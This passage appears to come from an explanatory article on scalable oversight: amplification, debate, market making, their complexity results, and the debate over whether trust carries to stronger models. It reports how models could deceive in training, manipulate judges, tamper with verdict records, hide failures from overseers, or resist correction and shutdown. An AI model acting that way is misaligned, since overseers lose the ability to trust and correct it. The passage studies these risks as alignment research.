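Voting does nothing if all three attempts go wrong on the same steps. The 121-step tree is then back to a 30% chance of being entirely right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

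p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When pairs of models judged whether claims were true, the errors in their written answers had a correlation of about 0.25. With that correlation and error rates of 1%, two attempts would both fail on about 0.26% of steps, 26 times as often as if their errors were independent. The chance that a majority of three attempts gets every step in the tree right would be between 39% and 73%, depending on how often all three fail together.

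Adding more models to a panel of judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong, so using better models may not remove the correlation.

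Choosing models from different families doesn't help much either. Gorbett and colleagues also read models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depended on the models' accuracy as well as their similarity.

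The puzzle experiment was a favourable case because the model's mistakes were mostly random slips, which voting removes. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the same model twice in a test on 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. Even so, the model had repeated trouble with a few moves, one of which took 18 rounds of votes. Throwing out very long or badly formatted replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Misconceptions are harder to deal with, because a model that misunderstands a legal doctrine may do so in every attempt.

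H can detect some errors that two models share, without knowing the right answer, by looking for contradictions. For example, H can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one mistake. But if both answer no to the first question and yes to the second, their answers are consistent and this check doesn't detect the error.

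Voting also works only if answers can match. Christiano describes a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely. Three copies will rarely give the same answer, so a simple count can't identify the bad one. He suggests having the copies discuss their proposals and then vote for any they approve of. This lowers the error rate only if good copies can recognise each other's good answers more often than chance.

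### Tasks that resist splitting

Some problems may not split into pieces that people can solve separately. An engineer with a laser problem may find that the best fix is a different algorithm, or that the customer never needed such a precise laser. Someone has to understand most of the project to spot this, and a helper who sees only the question about the laser has no reason to look elsewhere. This is why large teams of engineers spend much of their time explaining things to each other. The research organisation Ought tried relays in which each person worked on a hard problem for about ten minutes before handing it over, and the results were discouraging.

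A relay of strangers is a severe test, though. Ten minutes may not even be enough to understand the problem, and a trained model could learn a shared method and use it thousands of times. Amplification doesn't need to split the problem perfectly. In the laser example, H could ask one copy whether the problem disappears if the requirements change. But H has to think of that question, or at least of asking X what to ask, and the experiments described here don't establish how often people would.

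Other tasks seem to need search. For example, the designer of a cipher wants to know whether anyone could break it. If H has to write out the subquestions that lead to a successful attack, H apparently has to be an expert codebreaker, and even then might only find attacks that experts already know.

Christiano replies that H can use amplification to search. H asks two copies of X to solve the problem, adds one randomly generated attempt, and keeps the best of the three. X learns from that attempt, and over many rounds this works much like reinforcement learning. H needs to recognise a successful attack but doesn't need to know how to invent one.

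The reply shows that amplification can search, but a search for whatever H approves of can find answers that merely fool H, which is the reward hacking that amplification is meant to avoid. Christiano accepts this and would prefer a safer way of splitting the task wherever one exists. Where trial and error is the only option, he thinks the amplified judge will have to find a way to make the attempts safe to use.

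### The debate game

Debate gives the job of finding the important subquestions to models that compete to find them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the game as follows:

1. Two models, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who said the most useful true thing.
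5. One model's gain is the other's loss.

A model learns to debate by playing against a copy of itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go and chess. As in RLHF, a second model can predict the judge's verdicts and score most of the debates. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. It shouldn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure after Bob's opening answer, having forgotten about the passport.

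The debaters only have to follow the line of argument that decides the matter, not list everything relevant about the two places. If Alice answers the point about the expedited service by switching to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska.

The case for debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose Alice and Bob debate which travel destination is best, and a judge picks the winner. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so her best move is to name the best one. As long as the judge can compare any two places, two statements are enough to find the best of thousands. Similarly, a novice at Go can't tell whether a move is good but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game.

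Neither debater has to defend a false answer, because both can choose the true one and compete to explain it best. A debater can also claim that a question is too hard to settle within the word limit. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward this claim only if the debater defends it successfully, since otherwise debaters could win every time by pleading ignorance.

Debate also depends on whether people can judge well enough. A judge who already believes a falsehood may reject a correct argument against it. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, selecting people who judge well, or training them, but they leave the central claim to be tested by experiment.

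### What a simple judge can decide

Irving and colleagues support their claim with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human with a polynomial-time judge, a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. This is the usual standard for practical computation.

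On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one model can show it a solution to check, the judge can handle NP, which includes problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If an opponent can reply once, the judge can handle problems one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, and further replies extend this to higher levels. If the number of statements can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

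To see why, write q for the question, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on for the statements, and H for the judge. Alice, who argues for "yes", can win against every possible defence exactly when

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes.

"There is" stands for Alice's choices and "for every" for Bob's. By a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written in this form, with a judge that runs in polynomial time. Therefore, if both sides play perfectly, Alice wins when the true answer is yes and Bob wins when it is no.

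Counting primes shows how little work the judge has to do. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. Bob asks her how many are below 500,000, and her answer and her total together determine her count for the upper half. At least one of the two counts must be wrong, since correct counts would add up to the correct total. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The same method would take about 300 rounds for all numbers of up to 300 binary digits, a range far too large for any computer to check one number at a time.

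The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the error. If he can't work that out, the theorem doesn't apply, which is the problem with obfuscated arguments.

Another difficulty arises when the debate is about a simulation in which each step is partly random. Alice could choose results that are plausible at every step but lead to an extremely unlikely outcome, and Bob couldn't identify any one step as false. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game.

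### A debate about pixels

To test the game without language, Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a pixel and couldn't lie about its value.

The judge was a small neural network already trained to recognise digits from random pixels. A search program, rather than trained models, chose the debaters' moves. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge directly, which approximates very strong play. The table shows how often the judge reached the correct digit.

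| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change digit | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The comparison with random pixels is fair, even though the judge chose between only two digits when the liar had to commit. The liar could try all nine wrong digits on each image and won if any one of them fooled the judge. Rejecting all nine is about as hard for the judge as picking the right digit out of ten.

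Commitment made a large difference because it stopped the liar from adapting its claim to the pixels the judge had seen. The order of play mattered less. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest debater won 90.4% of games when moving second and 87.4% when moving first.

Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink. To prove that a digit isn't an 8, an honest debater would want to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow it. The honest debater had an advantage in this game, but a smaller one when it couldn't present the best evidence.

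Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the judge decides whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog. Each debater can say anything but can reveal only one pixel. If Alice falsely says that a spot is green, Bob can reveal a pixel there and win. If he doesn't, the judge can infer that she is telling the truth. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie, although they played the game only informally.

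### Two ways through the same tree

Amplification and debate can work on the same tree of questions. In the 121-step tree, the answer from amplification depends on every branch, while a debate follows only the branch in dispute. Alice answers the main question and its three subquestions, Bob picks a subanswer he says is wrong, and they go down a level to that subquestion. By the time they reach the bottom, they have disputed five claims. With ten levels below the top instead of four, the tree has 88,573 steps, and Alice and Bob dispute 11 claims.

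A judge who is right 99% of the time on each of five steps is right on all five 95% of the time, compared with 30% for all 121 steps in the tree. That comparison overstates debate's advantage, because the debaters choose which steps the judge evaluates. If the judge has a 1% chance of being wrong on each of the 121 steps, independently, there is about a 70% chance that the tree contains at least one step the judge would get wrong. A dishonest Bob who knows where that step is can steer the debate to it, even if everything Alice said was true.

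An honest Bob can use the same freedom to expose mistakes. Christiano sees this as the main advantage of debate. Amplification may never train on the question that would reveal an error deep in the tree, but a debater who can win by finding the error has a reason to look for it. The disadvantage is that debate rewards persuasion, unlike direct prediction and the basic form of amplification.

In theory, debate and amplification are about equally powerful. Games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, and recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification, both define the complexity class PSPACE. In practice, a short debate can do more than a shallow amplification tree. Amplification needs ten levels of pairwise comparisons to choose among 1,024 holiday destinations, while a debate needs only two statements, because the second debater can go straight to the best alternative.

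The human's work also differs, since in amplification the human has to come up with useful subquestions, but in debate only has to recognise which argument is better. Irving and colleagues point out that each method can borrow from the other. Developers could train the model that asks the subquestions to look for inconsistencies in the answers, or train debaters partly on statements written by people.

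### Training on both at once

Hubinger combines the two methods in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. The debaters are copies of Amp(M), a human who answers with help from model M, rather than copies of M itself as in ordinary debate. M is trained both to predict what the assisted human says and to win the debate.

One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a question. Amp(M) gives an argument, including the answer it supports.
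2. The system records the argument and how Amp(M) arrived at it, so that the other side can inspect M's workings with whatever tools are available.
3. Ask Amp(M) whether the argument settles the question. If it doesn't, Amp(M) argues for the other side, and the debate continues.
4. At the end, ask Amp(M) whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful. The winning side gets a reward and the losing side a penalty.
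5. Train M on these rewards and on the difference between its own answers and those of Amp(M), with a further penalty for catastrophic behaviour.

The simplest way of combining the signals is a weighted sum, which training tries to make as small as possible:

w × (difference between M's answers and Amp(M)'s) − (1 − w) × (debate reward) + (penalty for catastrophic behaviour).

If w is 1, the debate reward disappears and M learns by amplification, and if w is 0, M learns from the debate. Developers can change w gradually during training. The scheme also partly adjusts itself, because debates will be short when amplification gives good answers and longer when it doesn't.

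Hubinger wants training to end close to pure amplification, using the debate reward to help the model M learn along the way. He argues that perfect imitation leads to HCH, which is at least a tree of people that we can reason about part by part, while nobody knows what superhuman play in a debate would look like.

A commenter questioned whether the proposal keeps the benefits of debate. The case for debate concerns the equilibrium between two players who are both trying to win, but here a human who isn't playing to win helps to write each argument. The commenter compared this to advising a rock-paper-scissors player who dislikes paper and plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. The best adviser recommends paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%, so that the person ends up playing each equally often. Training the adviser to win therefore favours uneven advice, while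 training it to imitate the person favours copying their even mix.

Hubinger replied that this matters little if training ends in amplification. He also expects M to become nearly identical to Amp(M) in the limit, which would restore the usual equilibrium if developers shifted the weight towards debate instead. Another commenter doubted that the rewards would teach M to argue for opposite sides. If a right answer would convince the judge, M may learn to give it on every turn.

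## Predicting the judge's verdict after all the arguments

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) trains one model to match the judge, as in direct prediction, and another to persuade the judge, as in debate, then keeps only the predictor. The predictor, M, estimates what the judge will think at the end of an exchange. The second model, the adversary, looks for arguments that would make the judge think something else. Once the adversary has no arguments left that make a difference, M's prediction should match what the judge would conclude after hearing everything relevant.

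### How a round works

In the simplest version, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and training goes like this:

1. M predicts the probability that the judge will give to "yes" at the end.
2. The adversary writes whatever text should move the judge furthest from that prediction.
3. M reads the text and predicts again.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until M's predictions stop changing or they reach a limit of T rounds.
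5. The judge reads the question and everything the adversary wrote, and gives a verdict.
6. Training moves all of M's predictions towards that verdict. It rewards the adversary for each argument according to how far M's prediction moved.

M's next prediction stands in for the judge's reaction to each argument, so the judge has to give only one verdict per question. Write p* for that verdict and pₜ for M's prediction after t arguments. The adversary's reward for its next argument is then

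|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|,

and M's penalty for each prediction is

−p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ),

which is smallest when the prediction equals the verdict.

Suppose the question is whether a contract caps a supplier's liability for leaking customer data. Early in training, the exchange might look like this:

| Arguments so far | M's prediction | M's penalty | The adversary's next argument | Change in prediction |
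|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.64 | Section 14 removes the cap for data leaks | 45 points |
| 1 | 35% | 0.86 | Schedule B replaces section 14 and restores the cap | 37 points |
| 2 | 72% | 0.61 | Schedule B doesn't cover deliberate leaks | 3 points |
| 3 | 69% | 0.61 | Nothing that moves the prediction | 0 points |

The judge reads the three arguments and gives a probability of 70%. M's worst prediction was 35%, because it accepted the argument about section 14 without accounting for the reply. M is also penalized for error in its opening prediction, so it does best by accounting for the whole exchange from the start. After training on many contracts, it should open at about 70%, and the adversary should find few arguments that change its prediction much.

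Developers then discard the adversary and use M's opening prediction as the answer. For questions that need more than a yes or no, M assigns a probability to each final answer the judge might write. The adversary can then argue for any answer, whereas a debate covers only the two the debaters chose.

### Why a stable prediction should be informative

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. The price of a contract is an estimate of the event's probability. Suppose the price is 60 cents, and a trader can do something that raises the probability to 90%. The trader buys 100 contracts for $60, takes the action, and can expect $90 back. A trader who can lower the probability profits by betting against the event.

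If the price stays at 60 cents even though traders could act like this, it must already reflect whatever they could do, even if none of them has done anything yet. In Hubinger's scheme, the event is the judge's verdict, the actions are arguments, M sets the price and the adversary trades. A stable prediction should therefore mean that no available argument would change the judge's mind.

The judge can still be wrong, and Hubinger accepts that a false argument may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every counterargument. As a partial remedy, he suggests saving a copy of the adversary with each argument it writes, so that the adversary can question that copy in later rounds. If the argument about section 14 had quoted a clause that doesn't exist, the adversary could earn a large reward by exposing the lie, because that would swing M's prediction back. This helps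 only with lies that questioning can expose, and it does nothing to keep M honest. Because M is the model people will use, Hubinger adds separate checks on it.

Another problem is that the adversary's first text might both change the judge's mind and persuade the judge to ignore everything after it. Later arguments would then have no effect, and M's predictions would be perfectly stable. The commenter who raised this problem noted that debate has the same weakness.

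The order of the arguments can matter too. If earlier arguments influence the judge more, a judge who read about section 14 last might have given 50% instead of 70%, and M could be stable at either figure. Stability also means only that no single further argument would change the verdict. Two arguments that work only in combination, and are too long to fit into one turn, could still change it.

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) require that the order of the evidence not matter in their design. They propose a market for questions such as which of two AI models is better at a task, where the evidence traders submit settles the outcome. The market closes after a fixed number of pieces of evidence, then picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that more pieces support.

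Counting removes the effect of order, but traders can still choose which evidence to submit. Suppose the odds are set so that a lead of five percentage points gives a 62% chance of winning. A trader has ten pieces of evidence, five for each model, and submits only the five that favour model A. If all the other evidence splits evenly, A's chance rises from 50% to 62% if the market closes at 100 pieces, but only to about 51% if it closes at 1,000. In market making, the adversary has a reason to bring up missing evidence if it would move M's prediction, but only while there are rounds left.

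### An adversary that doesn't plan ahead

Hubinger's scheme resembles Katja Grace's older proposal for buying the truth from a liar, in which you pay the liar whenever new information changes your mind. Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work, because the liar would earn more by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger's answer is to use a myopic adversary, which considers only the reward for its current argument and so has no reason to save anything for later.

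Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage. Debate needs models that optimize only for the current debate, since a model that optimizes for later ones might behave well in training so that it can misbehave afterwards. Checking for this means finding out how far ahead a model plans. For market making, inspectors only need to find out whether a model plans ahead at all, which he thinks is considerably easier.

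A commenter doubted that training would stabilize even so, and gave this example. Suppose 620 of 1,000 coins show heads, and the question is how many do. M and the adversary can see all the coins. The judge sees one coin per argument and counts each unseen coin as half a head, so each coin the adversary reveals moves the judge's estimate up or down by half a head.

If M predicted the final estimate correctly from the start, the adversary would earn nothing. The adversary could do better by revealing coins at random, because M couldn't predict which coin would come next, so its estimates would keep changing.

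Hubinger replied that his intended adversary wouldn't do this, because it would take M's current prediction as given and look for the best argument against it, ignoring how its own habits had shaped that prediction. The commenter asked how to train such an adversary. Hubinger suggested using reinforcement learning that rewards each step separately and inspecting the model's internal workings, but conceded that nobody knew whether this would work.

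### Letting the judge rely on M

The same commenter argued that market making needs much longer exchanges than debate. Suppose a judge who can add only two numbers at a time wants the sum of a list of a million numbers. Debaters could settle it in about 20 rounds by repeatedly halving the list, as in the prime-counting example. In market making, the judge has to work out the total from the arguments and has no reason to trust the adversary's claim about half the list, so the arguments would have to cover the numbers a pair at a time.

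Hubinger's solution is to let the adversary cite M's own answers. The judge accepts only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number in it is that number.
- M gives x as the sum of the first half of the list and y as the sum of the second half, and x + y = z, so the sum of the whole list is z.

Suppose M has to sum the list 3, 5, 2, 7. If M gives the wrong sum for any single number, the adversary can correct it with the first kind of argument, so M's only stable answers for the single numbers are 3, 5, 2 and 7. If M then gives 9 as the sum of 3 and 5, the adversary can cite M's own answers for 3 and for 5, and the judge can see that they add up to 8. The same kind of argument makes 9 the only stable answer for 2 and 7, and then 17 the only stable answer for the whole list.

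This is a proof by induction. If M is right about all shorter lists, it must be right about the next longer one too. The trained M gives the total of a million numbers without any arguments.

The judge can check that x + y = z, but not whether x and y are correct. Early in training, M will often be wrong about x and y, and the judge's verdict will then train M on the sum of two wrong numbers. M's answers can also support each other in a circle. Suppose M outputs 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2. The adversary can defend either claim by citing the other, and the algebra is valid. If the equations were too long for the judge to check, the judge would see nothing wrong. In a debate, the opponent could point out the circle if it was short enough to fit into the exchange.

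Another participant in the discussion expected M to be right more often about short lists than long ones, so that correct answers would spread from short lists to longer ones during training. That seems plausible for sums. But a question about a city's transit system has no obvious shorter version, and if the judge can't tell which questions are simpler, M has no reliable answers to build on.

### How far the methods reach in theory

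Hubinger later compared market making with other alignment proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extending the approach Irving and colleagues used for debate. The judge is again a polynomial-time program, and it can also consult M. A method reaches a complexity class if the judge has some strategy under which an optimal M would answer every question in that class correctly. The table follows the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, in which each class includes the ones above it.

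| Class | Problems it contains | Methods that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those a program can solve in polynomial time | Imitating the judge |
| PSPACE | Those a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory | Debate |
| EXP | Those a program can solve in exponential time | Market making; amplification with replies the judge can read in full |
| NEXP | Those whose solutions a program can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
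| R | Those a program can solve with unlimited time and memory | Market making with pointers; amplification with pointers |

Pointers, which are short references to texts of any length, let the judge work with documents too long to read. These results are lower bounds, so a method might be more powerful than the table shows.

R stands for "recursive", an older word for computable. The class contains every yes-or-no problem that some program is certain to answer, however long it takes. It leaves out problems that no program can solve in general, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

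The proof for market making works like the one for sums. Suppose a program will output yes or no after a trillion steps. The judge checks a single step and relies on M's prediction of what the program will output from there. If the program is one step from finishing, the judge can check the answer directly, so M has to be right. If it is two steps away, the judge checks one step and M is already right about the last one. The same reasoning extends back to the start of the program. The judge needs pointers because the program's memory may be too long to read.

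The judge therefore relies on M for 999,999,999,999 of the trillion steps. The proof shows that M's answer is correct if M is optimal, but it doesn't show that the judge could verify the answer. One commenter pointed out that nobody can build a machine that solves all these problems in a reasonable time, so no real M will be optimal. On that view, proofs about an optimal M don't show that a real one is safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what would happen if M were optimal, but agreed that developers would need other guarantees for when it isn't.

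A higher place in the table is therefore weak evidence that a method works better in practice. In the proof for debate, the debaters narrow a disagreement down to one point, which real debaters might also do, but nobody expects people to supervise AI by checking a program one step at a time.

### Round ten or the limit

The length of the exchange affects what M learns. In the coin example, suppose training always stops after ten arguments. The judge has then seen ten coins and assumes 495 of the other 990 are heads, so the final estimate must lie between 495 and 505. M can count all 620 heads, but training pushes it to predict the judge's answer of about 500. If the exchange ran for 1,000 arguments, the judge would reach 620.

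One commenter raised the same problem for questions that take people a very long time to settle. For example, the judge might be an educated person in 1690 deciding whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries since then and still disagree. A prediction of that judge's verdict after a fixed number of arguments might reflect little more than the judge's background and temperament.

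Hubinger intends the exchange to continue until the predictions converge, however long that takes, but developers can only train on exchanges that finish. Suppose every training question settles within eight rounds. A model that predicts the judge's verdict at round ten and one that predicts the verdict in the limit will give the same answers to all of these questions and receive the same penalties, so more training on such questions can't distinguish between them.

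Suppose that on a new question the judge would stay at 30% for 100 rounds and then settle at 90%. One model answers 30% and the other answers 90%. Neither answer would necessarily look suspicious, and the people asking can't run the full exchange to find out which is right.

Hubinger didn't claim to know which model training would produce. He expected a deceptive model if developers merely scaled up the methods of the time. He guessed that if M did try to report the judge's verdict after some number of rounds, it would average over many possible lengths instead of stopping at a fixed one. For example, with a 1% chance of stopping after each round, such a model would give about 52% in the example above. It would be hard to distinguish from the other two on the training questions.

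Developers could instead end training exchanges at random, so that M can't learn to predict one particular round. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses random endings in a market for questions whose answers nobody can check. The market has some chance of closing after each report. It then pays most participants according to how close they came to the final prediction, on the reasoning that a better-informed prediction can stand in for the truth.

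In market making, exchanges with a 10% chance of stopping after each round would average ten rounds. About 12% would go past 20 rounds, but only one in 38,000 would go past 100. M would get some training on longer exchanges, but almost none on a question like the one about democracy. The random endings would also train M to predict an average over different stopping points rather than the limit.

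The difference would matter most for a decision that people have to make quickly and can't take back. The commenter's example was whether to support a proposed system of government run by AI. Hubinger preferred to avoid such decisions while people are still working things out, though he acknowledged that this might not be possible.

### A version built from language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, built a market-making system from existing language models. M gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy of the same model, the trader, was told to write one sentence that would move that probability as far as possible, without making anything up. M then considered the trader's arguments and judged again. This repeated until M had made ten judgements or its last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other.

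The researchers tested 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers, covering common misconceptions, everyday dilemmas, general knowledge and two kinds of moral judgement. They compared the accuracy of M's first and last judgements. The table shows the average gain for each family of models in percentage points.

| Family | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Dilemmas (Scruples) | General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | Everyday morality (ETHICS) | Justice (ETHICS) |
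|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 5 models | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen, 7 models | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| Llama, 4 models | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

Results varied widely around the averages, both between models and between question sets. Qwen 8B gained between 11 and 18 points on every question set, while OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model got worse on four of the five. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Gho and colleagues found the largest gains in mid-sized models, and suggest that the largest models were already too accurate or too confident to benefit. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but don't break this comparison down by model or question set.

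It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the trader. M made only its first judgement without help, and some models might have done better simply by thinking again. The stopping rule was also loose, since it counted successive probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 as settled even though M had just changed its answer from no to yes and its probability was still rising.

The system shares the back-and-forth of Hubinger's proposal but leaves out its central step. Gho and colleagues didn't train M or the trader, and M had no human verdict to predict. Its task was to give the right answer, as determined by an answer key. The experiment therefore tests whether a model improves when a copy of itself argues with it, not whether a model can learn to predict what a better-informed judge would conclude.

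M also can't simply stand in for a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the effect of debate on weaker language models ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they used identical models and yes-or-no questions, and assumed both models would act in good faith. Hubinger's adversary isn't instructed to be truthful, and it gets the same reward for moving M's prediction whether its argument is true or false.

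Market making has attracted little further work. The AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* is a stub that lists three posts, including Hubinger's original. He had called for fine-tuning a language model with the full procedure to test whether it gets better at predicting what people think after they read the relevant arguments.

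## The case that trust does not carry over to stronger models, and the replies

Debate, amplification and market making all improve the judge with help from models, and in later rounds the helpers are models trained in earlier rounds. Defenders hope that if people can rely on the first helper, they can rely on the next one too, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sees no reason to expect this.

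Yudkowsky and Irving argued for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment theory. In gustaf's transcript, Yudkowsky is pessimistic that current human institutions or their "close neighbors" could align superintelligence, so in his view modest reforms wouldn't be enough.

Yudkowsky had earlier challenged defenders of these methods to name the simple principle that stops bad judgements from producing bad results. Majority voting does this when judges make mistakes independently, but nobody has found an equally simple principle for mistakes that every judge shares.

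Sceptics make three claims, and someone could accept one without the others. They argue that a weak judge can't recognise good reasoning above its own level, that a chain of models is at most as trustworthy as its first model, and that success with present models is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

### Reasoning above the judge's level

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, argues that people who rate answers make predictable errors, and that a model trained on their ratings learns those errors too. He adds that if a system is smarter than people in some field, they can't check all the possibilities it considered, so they can't tell whether it chose a plan for the reason it gives.

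Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength soon becomes a bad Go player, because it learns moves that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. The same happens to Irving, once a strong amateur, when he plays too many games against much weaker players. A judge of fixed ability is like the weak opponent, and more training makes the problem worse.

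Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim about checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. An engineer who could never have designed a new battery can still charge it and measure how long it lasts.

The battery is an easy case, though, because the test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the design. A plan for keeping a superintelligent system under control has no such test, at least not one that people could safely fail. Irving expects models to make faster progress on alignment theory than on research that depends on human judgement, because a computer can check a proof, and he wants to use that advantage. But somebody still has to decide what to prove. Resolution, the nonprofit research organisation where he is chief scientist,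 suggests in its founding statement that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. For example, a valid proof that a system is "honest" would be of little use if the definition of honesty allowed the system to mislead people by staying silent.

A different reply is that in debate, the judge only has to assess the step in dispute, not the whole argument. This works if an honest debater can find the faulty step.

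Debate also works only if the models stick to debating. Winning a hard debate takes planning, and a model that plans well may find an easier way to win, such as manipulating the judge or tampering with the computer that records the verdict. A model that can't plan this well is safer, but it may be unable to work out anything the judge doesn't already know. Defenders of debate have to hope there is a range of ability where models are useful but can't yet win by cheating, or rely on other safeguards to stop them.

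### Whether a chain can be better than its first link

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky argued that a large group of agents doesn't inherit its members' good intentions if the group understands things the members don't. He illustrated this with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who speaks no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. From outside, the room seems to hold a conversation in Chinese. If the room orders dinner, the person inside can't make it order the dish he wants, because he doesn't know he is ordering.

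In amplification, the person would be one of many copies answering subquestions. Even if every copy were honest and careful, the final answer could serve a purpose that none of them would approve of, and reading the subquestions might not reveal it.

Even without anything this strange, trust can wear away. Suppose each generation of models has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and a generation that goes wrong never recovers. After ten generations, the chance that the latest one is trustworthy is

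0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

Christiano's answer to "never recovers" was that generations might recover. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he described a model that helps people notice and fix its mistakes. If it were slightly wrong about what they want, it would still help them correct this, and its successor should be better. He called this a broad basin of attraction, since models that start anywhere near good behaviour would move closer to it.

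A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let e be the number of bad decisions a model makes in every 1,000, r the share of those errors that its successor inherits, and s the number of new errors that training adds. The successor then makes

r × e + s

bad decisions in every 1,000. Suppose the first model makes ten, and each round of training adds one. If successors inherit half the errors, the number falls to six, then four, then three, and settles at two. The chain ends up much better than its first link. If each error instead leads to 1.2 errors in the successor, because it learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses, the number rises to 13, then about 17, then 21.

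So a chain can be better than its first link. Whether it improves depends on r, which is below 1 only if something in the process reveals inherited errors. That could be a fact about the world, another model with different blind spots, or a person who notices that two answers conflict. If all the judges share a misconception, r is 1 for that misconception however many rounds follow.

Yudkowsky also doubts that a model that mostly accepts correction would help fix its remaining errors. *AGI Ruin* argues that accepting correction conflicts with pursuing goals, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once someone has switched the system off or changed its goals. On this view, a more capable model would be more inclined to protect its errors than to report them.

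Irving thinks training could have both a good basin and a bad one, in which case it matters a lot where training starts. He thinks it's also possible that the training method has no good resting point, so that training for long enough always ends badly. The order of development is a further problem, because weaker models come first and have to guide the stronger ones, and Irving says nobody knows whether this works. If developers could instead send a perfectly aligned superintelligence back in time to supervise all the weaker models leading up to it, he thinks that might work even with today's algorithms.

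Defenders point out that the overseers improve as well. The model that oversees the fifth generation is much more capable than the one that oversaw the first, so it can find failures that earlier overseers, or people, would have missed. This is a good answer to the objection that an unaided human can't supervise a superintelligence. But the system being overseen has also improved and may hide its failures better. The overseer must also report the failures it finds, and people have to trust it to do so.

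That is why defenders usually want small steps. A model that people have tested would oversee one only slightly more capable, or take over a little more of the research needed to align it. *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of a research programme, set out a plan of this general kind. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to help align far more capable systems. OpenAI disbanded the programme's team less than a year later.

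### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

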